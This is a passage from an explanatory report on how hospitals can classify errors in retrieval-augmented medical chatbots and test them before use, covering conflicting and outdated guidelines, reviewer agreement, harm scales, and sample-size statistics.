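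The system did less well on other material. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered values, Llama scored −29.1 with the new system and about −40 with an ordinary prompt. The system was overconfident there, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. ClashEval includes drug doses, but these scores cover all its subjects, so they are weak evidence about medicine. On questions about housing law, most of which the models couldn't answer from memory, the system lowered Qwen's score from 11.4 to 2.0. The same could happen with a newly approved drug, because the model would have little knowledge to weigh against the documents.

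Answers took 5 to 6 seconds on the researchers' equipment, and the trained components may need retraining for new types of question. A hospital would also have to estimate how often the documents are right by checking a sample of retrieved passages, whereas Pham and Tran knew the true share because they had altered the facts themselves. An estimate based on common drugs might be too high for rare ones.

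### Making the conflict visible

The two-source report in step 3 can be useful even when the system can't choose an answer. The model writes one sentence based on the retrieved document, beginning "According to the provided information", and one based on its training, beginning "As far as I know". For the patient with glucose results of 132 mg/dL, it might give the 1995 chapter's threshold of 140 and then the threshold of 126 from its training. A clinician who saw both numbers would have a reason to check the chapter's date. The published scores measure the system's final answer, so they don't show whether readers make better decisions when they see both sources.

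Another approach alerts the model to the conflict. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TCR, that calculates three numbers before the model answers. They represent how well the document matches the question's subject, how factually consistent the two are, and whether the model can probably answer from memory. A small trained component converts these numbers into extra input for the model. Developers can inspect the numbers, but a clinician will see a warning only if the supplier builds one into the product.

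In the developers' own tests, TCR cut the rate at which misleading documents overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 percentage points compared with an ordinary prompt. It also raised the rate at which the model used documents to fill gaps in its knowledge by 21.4 points. The medical evidence is limited to a test on biomedical questions, without extra training on them. TCR scored 55.8 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 46.7 for prompting.

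Pham and Tran got much worse results when they tested TCR on Llama-3.1-8B. With correct facts, it scored 56.7, about the same as the ordinary prompt's 55.7, but with wrong facts it scored −41.5, far below the ordinary prompt's −19.1. This test isn't definitive, because they had to retrain TCR and fix three faults in the released code, and they were comparing it with their own system. Their ordinary prompt also told the model not to follow either source blindly, which may have made it harder to beat. Still, TCR needs an independent medical test before a hospital relies on it, because another team did not reproduce its benefit.

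A system can also show the reader both the passages that support a claim and those that contradict it. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use software to score how strongly each passage supports or contradicts a claim. They take claims whose correct supporting passages are already known and find the score cutoff that would include at least one of those passages for 90% of the claims. They set a separate cutoff for contradicting passages. For new claims of the same kind, the reader should see at least one truly supporting passage in at least 90% of cases where the retriever has found one. The same should hold for contradicting passages.

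One test of this approach paired claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph, which is similar to having two editions of a guideline. One claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One revision supported the claim with a count of 40,625, another contradicted it with 40,627, and the system showed the reader both. Across claims with evidence on each side, the system included a correct passage for both sides 84% of the time at the 90% setting.

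The guarantee weakened on a different set of claims, where the share of cases with a correct passage fell as much as 12.7 points below target. Jenkins and Cardei did not test medical questions, and a hospital would need labeled examples from its own field to set the cutoffs. The guarantee also applies only to passages the retriever finds. If the retriever returns the 1995 chapter and misses the current standards, the display will show support for a threshold of 140 and no current guideline that contradicts it.

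## How should the errors be classified?

Each design change fixes a particular fault. A relevance filter, for example, does nothing about an outdated guideline. A hospital that finds a wrong answer therefore has to identify the cause before asking anyone to change the system, and a classification gives reviewers a shared way to record it.

Two reviewers should give the same error the same label. Otherwise, a rise in errors may only mean that the reviewer changed. The label should also show who can fix the fault, such as the librarian who maintains the corpus or the supplier's engineers.

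Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

### Classifying by pipeline stage

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) group errors by the part of the system that caused them. They built a RAG system, tested it on questions from fields including finance, law and medicine, and sorted its errors into 16 types across four stages.

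| Stage | What goes wrong | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents into passages | Passages are too short, too long or cut off from words that explain them | Split at paragraphs or headings; let passages overlap |
| Retrieval | The search misses relevant passages or returns loosely related ones | Rewrite the question; combine keyword and vector search |
| Reranking | A second model drops a useful passage or promotes an irrelevant one | Train that model on examples from the field |
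| Writing the answer | The model invents, omits or misreads something, relies on memory, or answers when it should abstain | Check the draft answer; train the model to abstain |

An early fault often causes later ones. In one case, the useful passage called the Philippines "the country", so the retriever failed to match it to a question about typhoons in the Philippines. The model then gave a vague answer, but the original fault was in how the software had split the document. Leung and colleagues therefore labeled each error with the earliest stage that had gone wrong.

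Researchers labeled 377 errors by hand and built software to do the same. The software's labels matched theirs on the stage of the error in 57.8% of cases (a kappa of about 0.41) and on the error type in 40.3%. Of the 161 errors that the researchers attributed to retrieval, the software attributed 40 to the language model. A hospital that relied on the software's labels might replace its language model when it needed a better search.

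The labels were still accurate enough to guide repairs. After the researchers changed how the system split documents and gave the model more passages, total errors fell from 832 to 534 by the software's count. Errors attributed to splitting fell from 239 to 88, and errors attributed to retrieval fell from 262 to 130. Errors in writing the answer, which the changes did not target, rose slightly from 272 to 288.

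This scheme excludes faults in the corpus by design, so it has no label for an error caused by the 1995 diabetes chapter. A reviewer would have to attribute the error to the retriever or the model, even if both had worked as intended. The scheme also doesn't grade errors by harm.

### The citation-veneer grid

*Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model* (Harada, 2026) classifies the finished answer instead of the system's parts. "Citation veneer" means that an answer appears well sourced but is wrong, incomplete or unsupported. A reviewer tags each answer with the six letters CENHOV, capitalizing the letter for each feature that is present and leaving the rest in lower case.

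| Letter | Feature | When the reviewer writes a capital |
|---|---|---|
| C | Correct | The answer matches the reference answer and includes every qualifier a clinician needs |
| E | Evidence | The cited source supports the answer as stated |
| N | Numbers | All the necessary numbers are present and agree with the evidence |
| H | Hedging | The answer contains words such as "may" or "possibly" |
| O | Ornament | Promotional or decorative style could make the answer seem more certain |
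| V | Veneer | E is a capital and C is lower-case |

A plain, correct and well-supported answer gets the tag CENhov. The chatbot's reply based on the 1995 chapter would get cENhoV, because it is wrong by current criteria but the chapter supports it and contains the same number. The V can be worked out from C and E, but including it makes this dangerous combination easy to find in a long list.

Harada did not test the grid on a live chatbot. The main test used 30 fictional guideline passages, 120 questions and scripted answers in four styles: hurried, carefully checked, poetic and poster-like. Among the hurried answers, 93.3% counted as supported by evidence but only 73.3% as correct, and 25.8% received a V, compared with 3.3% of the carefully checked answers. These rates reflect how Harada set up the script, so they don't measure how common the problem is in practice. In a further check on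 12 public health claims and questions, eight of the hurried answers received a V.

The test does show how reviewers might use the tags. When Harada grouped the hurried answers by source passage, six of the nine answers about a passage on medication changes after hospital discharge had a V. An overall error rate would have hidden this cluster. The tags also distinguish differences in style from differences in content and evidence. The poster-like and carefully checked answers differed in every case, but their letters for content and evidence differed in only 21.7% of cases.

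Harada assigned all the labels alone, so nobody knows whether a second reviewer would agree. The rule for E looks especially hard to apply. The correct answers in the main test came from the cited passages, so a wrong answer should conflict with its own source. Yet judging from the percentages, Harada counted 31 of the 32 wrong hurried answers as supported. A stricter reviewer might mark many of these answers with a lower-case e, and the V would disappear.

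Harada also acknowledges that a life-threatening dosing error and a small mistake in a screening interval can get the same tag. The tag also doesn't record the cause. An error from an obsolete chapter would be tagged cENhoV whether that chapter was the only one available or the model had used it instead of a current one.

### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical text

Schemes for classifying errors in clinical summaries usually compare the text with its source. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose note-writing prompts they were testing.

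They defined a hallucination as a statement that the transcript didn't support, and divided hallucinations into four types. A fabrication adds something that nobody mentioned, and a negation denies a relevant fact. A causal error gives an unsupported cause for a condition, and a contextual error mixes unrelated topics. An omission leaves out relevant information about the current problem, the patient's history or the plan. They classed any error as "major" if it could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

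| Error | Number | Share of sentences checked | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 (16.7%) |

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. They emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were far more common. Omissions also accounted for most severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI advice on clinical consultations. A review that looks only for false statements would miss most of the serious errors in both studies.

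Other schemes use different categories. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborn intensive care, separates unsupported statements from those that contradict the patient's record. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* argues against counting every addition as an error, because a patient may need an explanation that the original document doesn't contain. It sorts errors into four types (factual, omission, noise and language) and grades each error as minor, major or critical.

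Checking a consultation note against the transcript works because the transcript is the best record of what people said. For a medical chatbot, the same check against the retrieved documents measures only faithfulness, so the reply based on the 1995 chapter would count as free of hallucinations.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes false or outdated facts and harmful or unsafe recommendations among its seven categories of medical hallucination. Outdated advice can be harmful, so reviewers could reasonably put the same answer in either category. It is therefore better to record the kind of error and its possible harm separately.

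### How much harm could the error do?

Medication-safety teams already have scales for harm. The index from NCC MERP (2022), a US council on medication errors, has nine categories. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, B to D cover errors without harm, E to H cover errors that harmed the patient, and I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

This index grades what happened, so it suits incidents that staff have already investigated. It doesn't suit testing before use, because test answers never reach a patient and even a fatal dose would fall into one of the lowest categories. For tests, reviewers need to grade what could happen if someone followed the answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) did this for incorrect next steps in patient care, using the World Health Organization's five levels: none, mild, moderate,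 severe and death.

Asgari and colleagues also considered the number of patients affected and the likelihood of the error. They class one death as "major" and several as "catastrophic". The number of patients matters for RAG because one outdated guideline can affect everyone whose clinician asks about that subject. Their likelihood bands are less suitable for a busy chatbot, because they rate an error that appears in fewer than 1% of outputs as "very low" likelihood. A system that gives 10,000 answers a day could make such an error nearly 100 times daily.

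Reviewers often disagree about harm even when they agree about correctness. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical answers across languages, two raters assessed 128 answers without seeing each other's scores. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.70 for correctness but only 0.22 for harm. They gave the same harm label 82.8% of the time, but one label was so common that they would have agreed on about 78% of answers by chance.

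Most of the two raters' disagreements about harm concerned unintelligible or evasive replies in Hausa to questions about emergencies. One rater judged these replies harmless because the text contained nothing dangerous, while the other judged them harmful because a person who needed urgent advice would not have received it. A written rule could have settled in advance whether to count such replies as harmful.

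Agreement was even lower in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), where radiologists graded the severity of wrong answers as low, moderate or high with a kappa of 0.02. AI models used as judges can also disagree about severity. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), two of them reached a kappa of 0.856 for accuracy but 0.369 for severity.

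By contrast, raters in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* reached an agreement score of 0.859 when they sorted wrong diagnoses into five causes, such as ignoring a key clue. Practice may improve agreement about harm. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme with 14 types of failure and five-point scales for how often an error occurs, how severe it is and how easy it is to detect. Agreement improved between two rounds of review and was good for severity by the second. However, the 36 hospital summaries came from only four patients, so familiarity with the cases may have helped.

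If reviewers can't agree on five levels of harm, they can ask whether the error could change a clinical decision. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) evaluated a system that answers questions from the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The paper used this threshold and found such errors in 33 of 469 answers (7.0%). The journal version, *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, describes a separate assessment of whether the retrieved sources supported each answer.

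### A combined classification

The table below combines these schemes with earlier research on knowledge conflicts. A reviewer chooses one entry from each column, and the entries need not come from the same row.

| Where the error arose | What kind of error it is | How much harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Corpus:** a document is false, superseded or missing | **Wrong:** the claim was never sound | None |
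| **Retrieval:** the system failed to supply a useful passage that was in the corpus | **Outdated:** the claim was once accepted advice | Mild |
| **Choice between sources:** the model followed the less reliable source | **Wrong subject:** the evidence concerns another drug, disease or patient group | Moderate |
| **Use of the evidence:** the model misread a good passage or left out part of it | **Omitted:** the answer lacks something the reader needs | Severe |
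| **Citation:** the reference does not support the statement | **Overconfident:** the answer is more certain than the evidence allows | Death |
| **Wording:** the phrasing misleads although the facts are right | | |

In the column for where the error arose, the entries for retrieval and use of the evidence come from Leung and colleagues, with splitting and reranking counted as retrieval. They did not cover the corpus, so that entry draws on *Large language models in healthcare*, a review that lists incomplete and outdated sources among the causes of RAG failures. The entry for choice between sources comes from Xu and colleagues' work on knowledge conflicts, and the entries for citation and wording adapt Harada's tags.

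The error types "wrong" and "outdated" come from the seven-category scheme for medical hallucinations, and "omitted" comes from Asgari and colleagues. "Wrong subject" is the fault that Caruzzo and colleagues measured in drug citations. "Overconfident" extends Harada's tag for hedging to cover answers that lack a warning the evidence requires. The harm levels come from the World Health Organization.

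Reviewers also need rules for choosing between entries. If several stages failed, they should record the earliest, as Leung and colleagues did. For harm, they should grade the worst reasonably likely result if someone followed the answer without checking it. An answer that omits urgent advice then counts as harmful even if it contains nothing false. Nobody has measured how well reviewers agree when they use this combination, so two of them should label the same errors independently before a hospital relies on the combination.

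### One wrong answer with two causes

In the fasting-glucose example, the chatbot followed the 1995 chapter and recommended a further test for a patient who already met the current criteria for diabetes. The error arose in the corpus, which contained a superseded chapter not marked as such, and its kind is "outdated". The harm could be moderate, because a missed diagnosis would delay treatment.

In a second invented case, the corpus contains only the current standards. The clinician asks about "non-insulin-dependent diabetes", an older term that the standards rarely use. The retriever returns passages about treatment but misses the diagnostic criteria. The model uses the figure of 140 from its training instead, gives the same advice as in the first case and cites the current standards.

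| | Old chapter retrieved | Current criteria missed |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arose | Corpus | Retrieval |
| Kind | Outdated | Outdated |
| Possible harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| CENHOV tag | cENhoV | cenhov |
| Remedy | Remove the chapter or mark it as superseded | Add current terms to the search; abstain if no passage gives the criteria |
| Who can fix it | The person who maintains the corpus | The supplier's engineers |

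Removing old documents wouldn't help in the second case, because the corpus doesn't contain any. Adding current terms to the search might help in the first case, but the search could still return the old chapter for the next question. The clinician gets the same advice in both cases, so a reviewer needs to see the retrieved passages to tell them apart. If the supplier doesn't provide these passages, the reviewer should record the error's origin as unknown instead of guessing.

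## How can clinicians test a system before it is used?

Clinicians can find many errors before a chatbot goes into service by asking it questions they already know the answers to. An ordinary test of this kind gives one accuracy score, which doesn't show whether retrieval helped or how the system would handle an outdated guideline. It is more useful to ask the same questions several times and change only the documents.

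### What published evaluations leave out

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical RAG systems from January 2024 to May 2026 and counted how many reported each kind of check.

| Check | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Quality of retrieval, separately from the answer | 47 of 157 (30%) |
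| Formal measure of safety | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| Whether citations are real and support the answer | 12 of 157 (8%) |
| Handling of conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (6%) |
| Agreement between human reviewers | 26 of the 94 that used them (28%) |
| Safeguards against bias in models used as graders | 15 of the 41 that used them (37%) |
| Any test with intended users or in clinical care | 17 of 157 (11%) |

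Most of these studies judged retrieval only by the final answer, so their results don't show whether an error came from a bad search or from a model that misread good passages. Some teams may have run checks they didn't report, and the review didn't rate the quality of the studies.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest what to evaluate at each stage, from tests on stored questions to everyday use. For tests with simulated cases, they suggest having experts write the cases, adding conflicting evidence, measuring retrieval separately and using at least one measure of safety. They stress that their list is not a validated checklist. It also doesn't include a recommended number of questions or a passing score.

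### A procedure in six steps

The procedure below draws on published suggestions and the experiments on conflicting and outdated evidence. There seems to be no study of the whole procedure, so nobody knows whether hospitals that follow it choose safer systems.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and the unacceptable errors | Published proposal: Zhao and colleagues suggest a safety measure suited to the task |
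| 2. List the documents with their dates and owners | Published proposals to describe the corpus and keep it current; recording each date and owner follows from the experiments on outdated guidelines |
| 3. Write local test questions | Published proposal for expert-written cases; the choice of difficult topics follows from the experiments |
| 4. Set the pass marks and the number of questions | Ordinary statistical practice |
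| 5. Run each question with different documents | Experiments on conflicting evidence |
| 6. Have two clinicians label the answers | Published proposal, and common practice in research |

### Define the use and list the documents

A statement of use should specify who will ask the chatbot questions, what they will ask about and what they will do with the answers. It should be specific enough to test, such as "Ward pharmacists will look up adult doses in the hospital's protocols" rather than "The chatbot will support clinicians." The hospital then lists the errors it won't accept, such as a dose more than twice the maximum, a missed contraindication, or advice to wait when a patient needs emergency care.

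The list of documents should give each one's title, publisher, edition, date and intended patients, and name the person who will remove it when a new edition appears. *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing* (Tu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse whose chatbot retrieved a 2014 guideline on pressure injuries. She followed its rule of turning the patient every two hours and missed early signs of deep tissue damage. The newer edition emphasizes individual schedules and closer monitoring. The paper gives no source for the case, so it may be hypothetical, but a list with dates would have shown that the guideline was an old edition before anyone used the system.

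Making the list can also reveal subjects that no document in the corpus covers. If the chatbot searches the open web, nobody can make a complete list, but the hospital can still ask the supplier which sites the search tool may use and which it cites most often.

### Write the questions

Some questions should come from staff, in their own words and with their usual abbreviations. The rest should cover situations in which retrieval is likely to fail:

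- **Recently changed guidance,** where the corpus or the model's training data may contain the old advice.
- **Drugs that are easy to confuse.** Hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety, for example, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Newly approved drugs also belong here, because Caruzzo and colleagues found more wrong-subject citations for them.
- **Patients who need different advice,** such as children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease.
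- **Local rules that a model can't have learned in training,** to check that the system uses its documents at all.
- **Questions that the corpus can't answer,** to check that the system abstains.

If a test question covers guidance that has changed, but the old and new recommendations lead to the same answer, the test can't show which one the chatbot used. Guan and colleagues therefore included a check on whether the current recommendation replaced or changed the earlier one for the same clinical decision.

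*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a study by Google researchers, describes a way to write such questions in bulk. A language model compared older and newer editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, and turned changes such as new diagnostic thresholds, first-line drugs and dose limits into patient cases. The study produced 630 cases on updated guidance and 731 on differences between US and international advice. A hospital could do the same with two editions of its own protocol. A clinician should check every case, because if the model misreads the new edition, its reference answer will also be wrong.

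The questions should cover several kinds of change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 real revisions to guideline recommendations and gave 14 models each old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of its answers but fully applied it in only 77.9%.

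The researchers examined the small open model Qwen3-4B in more detail. It kept outdated content in 3.0% of answers when the revision added a new recommendation, about 10% when the revision changed which patients a recommendation covered, and 10.7% when the revision changed a recommendation's strength or certainty. A test that used only new recommendations would therefore miss the changes this model handled worst.

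Clinicians should write the reference answers before anyone sees the chatbot's replies. In *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, a study of an assistant for patients recovering from surgery, two senior physicians wrote the reference answers from guidelines, discharge instructions and research papers. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* put its questions through three rounds of expert review and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones.

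*Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot*, a study of patient education in orthopedics, used a faster method. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions from the documents, and two surgeons checked and corrected the reference answers. But questions written from the documents can't reveal gaps in those documents.

### Set the pass marks and the number of questions

The hospital should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that has spent months on a project can easily find reasons to excuse a few bad answers. It might require that the chatbot make no severe errors on a sample of everyday questions, and that retrieval lead to wrong answers on no more than 3% of the questions the model gets right without it. The hospital should also limit how many questions can go unanswered, since the chatbot could otherwise avoid errors by declining to answer.

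A result of no severe errors means little without the number of questions. If the true rate of severe errors is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is

chance of no severe errors = (1 − r)^n

A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of answering 300 test questions without an error. A perfect result on 300 questions therefore gives an upper limit of about 1% for the true error rate, at 95% confidence. This limit is close to 3 divided by the number of questions.

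| Questions with no severe error | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the test does find severe errors, the hospital can calculate a range for the true rate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of questions n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

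If a system makes 6 severe errors on 300 questions, the observed rate is 2% and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be more than twice the observed one.

These calculations should guide the pass mark. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate of severe errors is below 2%, a system can make at most one such error in 300 questions. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would still fail this test about 44% of the time. A hospital that wants to reject bad systems without rejecting many good ones needs more questions.

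The limits are also valid only if the test questions are a random sample of what staff will ask. Questions chosen for their difficulty will probably produce more errors than everyday questions, so the hospital needs a separate sample of everyday questions to estimate the rate of severe errors. Asking 100 questions three times each doesn't count as 300 questions, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

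### Run each question with different documents

Most of this step comes from HealthContradict, in which Zhang and colleagues gave models a correct web page, an incorrect one, both, or neither. A hospital can replace the incorrect page with a superseded guideline and add a run in which the system searches as usual.

The table applies the six runs to the patient with two fasting glucose results of 132 mg/dL.

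| Run | What the model receives | Good answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | The question only | Diabetes | The model doesn't know the current threshold |
| Live search | Whatever the system retrieves | Diabetes, citing the current standards | A retrieval-induced error, if the model was right with no documents |
| Current document | The current standards | Diabetes | The model misreads or ignores good evidence |
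| Outdated document | The 1995 chapter | Diabetes, or a warning that the chapter is old | The model follows outdated text |
| Current, then outdated | Both | Diabetes, with a note that the threshold has changed | The old text overrides the new |
| Outdated, then current | Both | The same | The order matters, if the model was right with the current document first |

Comparing runs helps to locate a fault. If the chatbot is wrong with live search but right when given the current document, the problem is probably in the corpus or the search. If it is wrong both times, a better search alone won't help. In the Google study, web search raised adherence to newly updated guidance by 4.6 percentage points, but the models still did much worse than when they were given the guideline directly. Testing only with live search would not have shown how much of the problem came from finding the guideline.

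Clinicians need to decide in advance how to mark the run with only an outdated document. A model that reports the old threshold has reproduced its source accurately, so a hospital could reasonably accept the answer if it comes with a clear warning. A system that fails this run might still be safe with a well-maintained corpus, but its safety would depend on someone removing every superseded edition.

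Some questions have no outdated document to test with. If the question involves drugs that are easily confused, the hospital can use a passage about the wrong drug instead. For questions about uncontroversial advice that hasn't changed, the hospital needs only the runs with no documents and with live search.

Text pasted in for a test should resemble what the system normally gives the model. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* reports that models consistently did worse with complete reference pages than with condensed excerpts. Pasting in a whole guideline could therefore make a system perform worse in the test than it would with short passages.

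Each run should also start in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* did this when it tested chatbots on nerve pain from the lower back, and it asked every question three times.

### When the supplier won't switch retrieval off

Some products always search before they answer, and customers can't turn this off. The published proposals don't seem to cover this case, so the options below are practical substitutes.

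The best option is for the supplier to run the questions without documents while a hospital staff member watches or receives the complete logs. The supplier can also set up a test copy of the system with a corpus that the hospital controls. For example, the hospital could put only the 1995 chapter in that corpus to test how the system responds to outdated evidence, without changing the software.

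If the supplier refuses but names its language model, the hospital can often test that model directly. *Immersive, Interactive, Intelligent Patient Educational System for Venous Thromboembolism (ChatVTE)* compared a chatbot about blood clots with ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's web search turned off. Testing the model directly is less exact, because the supplier's product may use another version of the model and give it different instructions. If the plain model answers a question correctly and the product answers it wrongly, retrieval may have caused the error. A reviewer should check the retrieved passages before recording the error as retrieval-induced.

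Telling the chatbot to ignore its documents is a poor substitute, because Sun and colleagues found that a plausible passage can still mislead a model given this instruction.

If none of these options is available, the hospital can still measure how often the live answers are right and whether their citations support them, but not how many errors retrieval caused. That limit may be acceptable for a low-risk use, such as finding the right leaflet, but a hospital that wants the system for drug doses would have good reason to choose another supplier.

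### How a rise in accuracy can hide new errors

Suppose a hospital asks 200 questions and the model answers 150 correctly without retrieval. With live search, 12 of those 150 answers become wrong, and 20 of the 50 wrong answers become right.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 20 | 30 | 50 |
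| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

Retrieval raises accuracy from 75% to 79%, but it also causes the model to miss 12 of the 150 questions (8%) that it answered correctly without retrieval. A report that gave only the two accuracy figures would omit these errors and make retrieval look like a modest success. With a limit of 3% on such errors, the system would fail despite its higher accuracy.

The 12 errors and the 20 improvements may also differ in importance. If the improvements are minor details about diet and the errors include a tenfold overdose, the system has become more dangerous. Reviewers should therefore read all 12 wrong answers along with the passages retrieved for them. If nine of the errors came from one superseded protocol, removing it might correct all nine and raise accuracy to 83.5%.

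Some of the 12 may have nothing to do with retrieval. If the model answers each of the 150 questions correctly 95% of the time, asking them again without documents would produce seven or eight wrong answers. To allow for this, the hospital can run every question three times with live search and three times without documents, and count a retrieval-induced error only when most answers without documents are right and most with live search are wrong. With the same 95% reliability, this rule would record only about one false case among the 150 questions.

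The test also provides only weak evidence that retrieval raised accuracy overall. If retrieval were equally likely to improve or spoil an answer, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur by chance about one time in five.

### Have two clinicians label the answers

Two clinicians should label each answer independently, using the same table of origins, kinds and levels of harm, and a third should settle disagreements. They can first judge correctness and harm from the answer and the reference, then read the retrieved passages to find the origin of any error. If they read the passages first, a convincing one might persuade them that a wrong answer is right.

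The person who prepares the answers should shuffle them and hide which run each came from. Reviewers may still be able to tell, since those in the German guideline benchmark nearly always knew which answers had used retrieval. The hospital should also report how often the two clinicians agreed before the third stepped in. If they agreed little better than chance, they need clearer rules and should label the answers again before anyone compares the results with the pass marks.

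Correctness and completeness need separate labels. Zeng and colleagues had two clinicians assess 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample chosen to include many difficult cases. They found that 144 answers didn't fully apply the revised guidance, and that 61 of these were clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out or kept a minor error but were still acceptable. A single right-or-wrong label would either exaggerate the danger of those 83 answers or hide their flaws.

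### What automated grading can and cannot replace

Labeling takes a lot of time, so many researchers have a language model grade whether the chatbot's answers match the reference answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail when the reference contradicts what the grading model learned in training.

Researchers replaced the reference answers to general-knowledge and science questions with false ones and asked 13 models to grade answers against them. The models only had to compare the two texts, so an answer that matched the false reference should have counted as correct. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references but only 49.8% with randomly chosen false ones, which is no better than guessing.

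Plausible false references more closely resemble a change in medical guidance, because a revised recommendation usually looks sensible too. The next table shows how three of the models performed with plausible references on the same science questions.

| Grading model | Right decisions, original reference | Right decisions, false reference | Rejected answers that matched the false reference | Accepted answers that contradicted the false reference |
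|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.7% | 69.1% | 2.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o and Qwen made opposite errors. If a guideline had recently changed, a grader like GPT-4o might underrate a good chatbot by rejecting many answers that gave the new advice, while a grader like Qwen might overrate a bad one by accepting answers that gave the old advice. Qwen was also lenient with the original references, so conflict with its training explains only part of its errors.

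GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any set of questions, so newer graders may largely lack this weakness. But none of the datasets was medical. The graders also did worse on stable facts than on fast-changing ones, probably because they had learned the stable facts more firmly. Answers about a diagnostic threshold that changes after several decades could therefore be hard for them to grade.

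Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference only partly reduced its loss of accuracy on the science questions, from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random references and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss with random references to 66.2 points.

A hospital can test its own grader with 20 questions on changed guidance. For each question, the hospital gives the grader the current reference and two answers, one current and one outdated. A good grader should accept all 20 current answers and reject all 20 outdated ones. Telling the grader exactly what changed may also help. The Google researchers gave their grader this information and a checklist. They had adjusted it against physicians' ratings on 200 cases.

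Agreement between two grading models is weaker evidence than agreement with clinicians. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same 1,709 answers. The two models agreed 88.5% of the time on whether an answer fully applied the revised guidance, and disagreed on nearly 200 answers. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may also make some of the same errors, which their agreement would hide.

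Automated grading is most useful for large, repetitive jobs. Ordinary software can check that links work and quotations are genuine, and a grading model can find answers that changed between runs. Grading models also make it practical to repeat the whole test after the supplier updates the system. The orthopedic study used software to score relevance, retrieval quality and faithfulness, but an answer that accurately repeats an outdated protocol could still score well on all three.

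Clinicians still have to decide what the right answer is, how much harm an error could do, and whether an omission matters. They should read every answer that could involve a severe error and a random sample of the answers the grader passed. By the same sample-size calculation as before, if clinicians check 100 passed answers and find no missed error, the grader could still be missing errors in about 3% of the answers it passes.

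### What the test costs in clinicians' time

Published evaluations rarely report how long reviewers spent. An exception is the study of nerve pain, in which two reviewers received five hours of training before grading answers to nine questions. The estimate below uses that training time. The other times are assumptions, which a hospital should replace with its own after a short trial.

In the example, the hospital has 200 test questions. It runs each one once with no documents and once with live search, which gives 400 answers. If 90 of the questions concern changed guidance or easily confused drugs, the four runs with inserted documents add another 360. The hospital also collects 300 everyday questions to estimate the rate of severe errors, and runs these only with live search.

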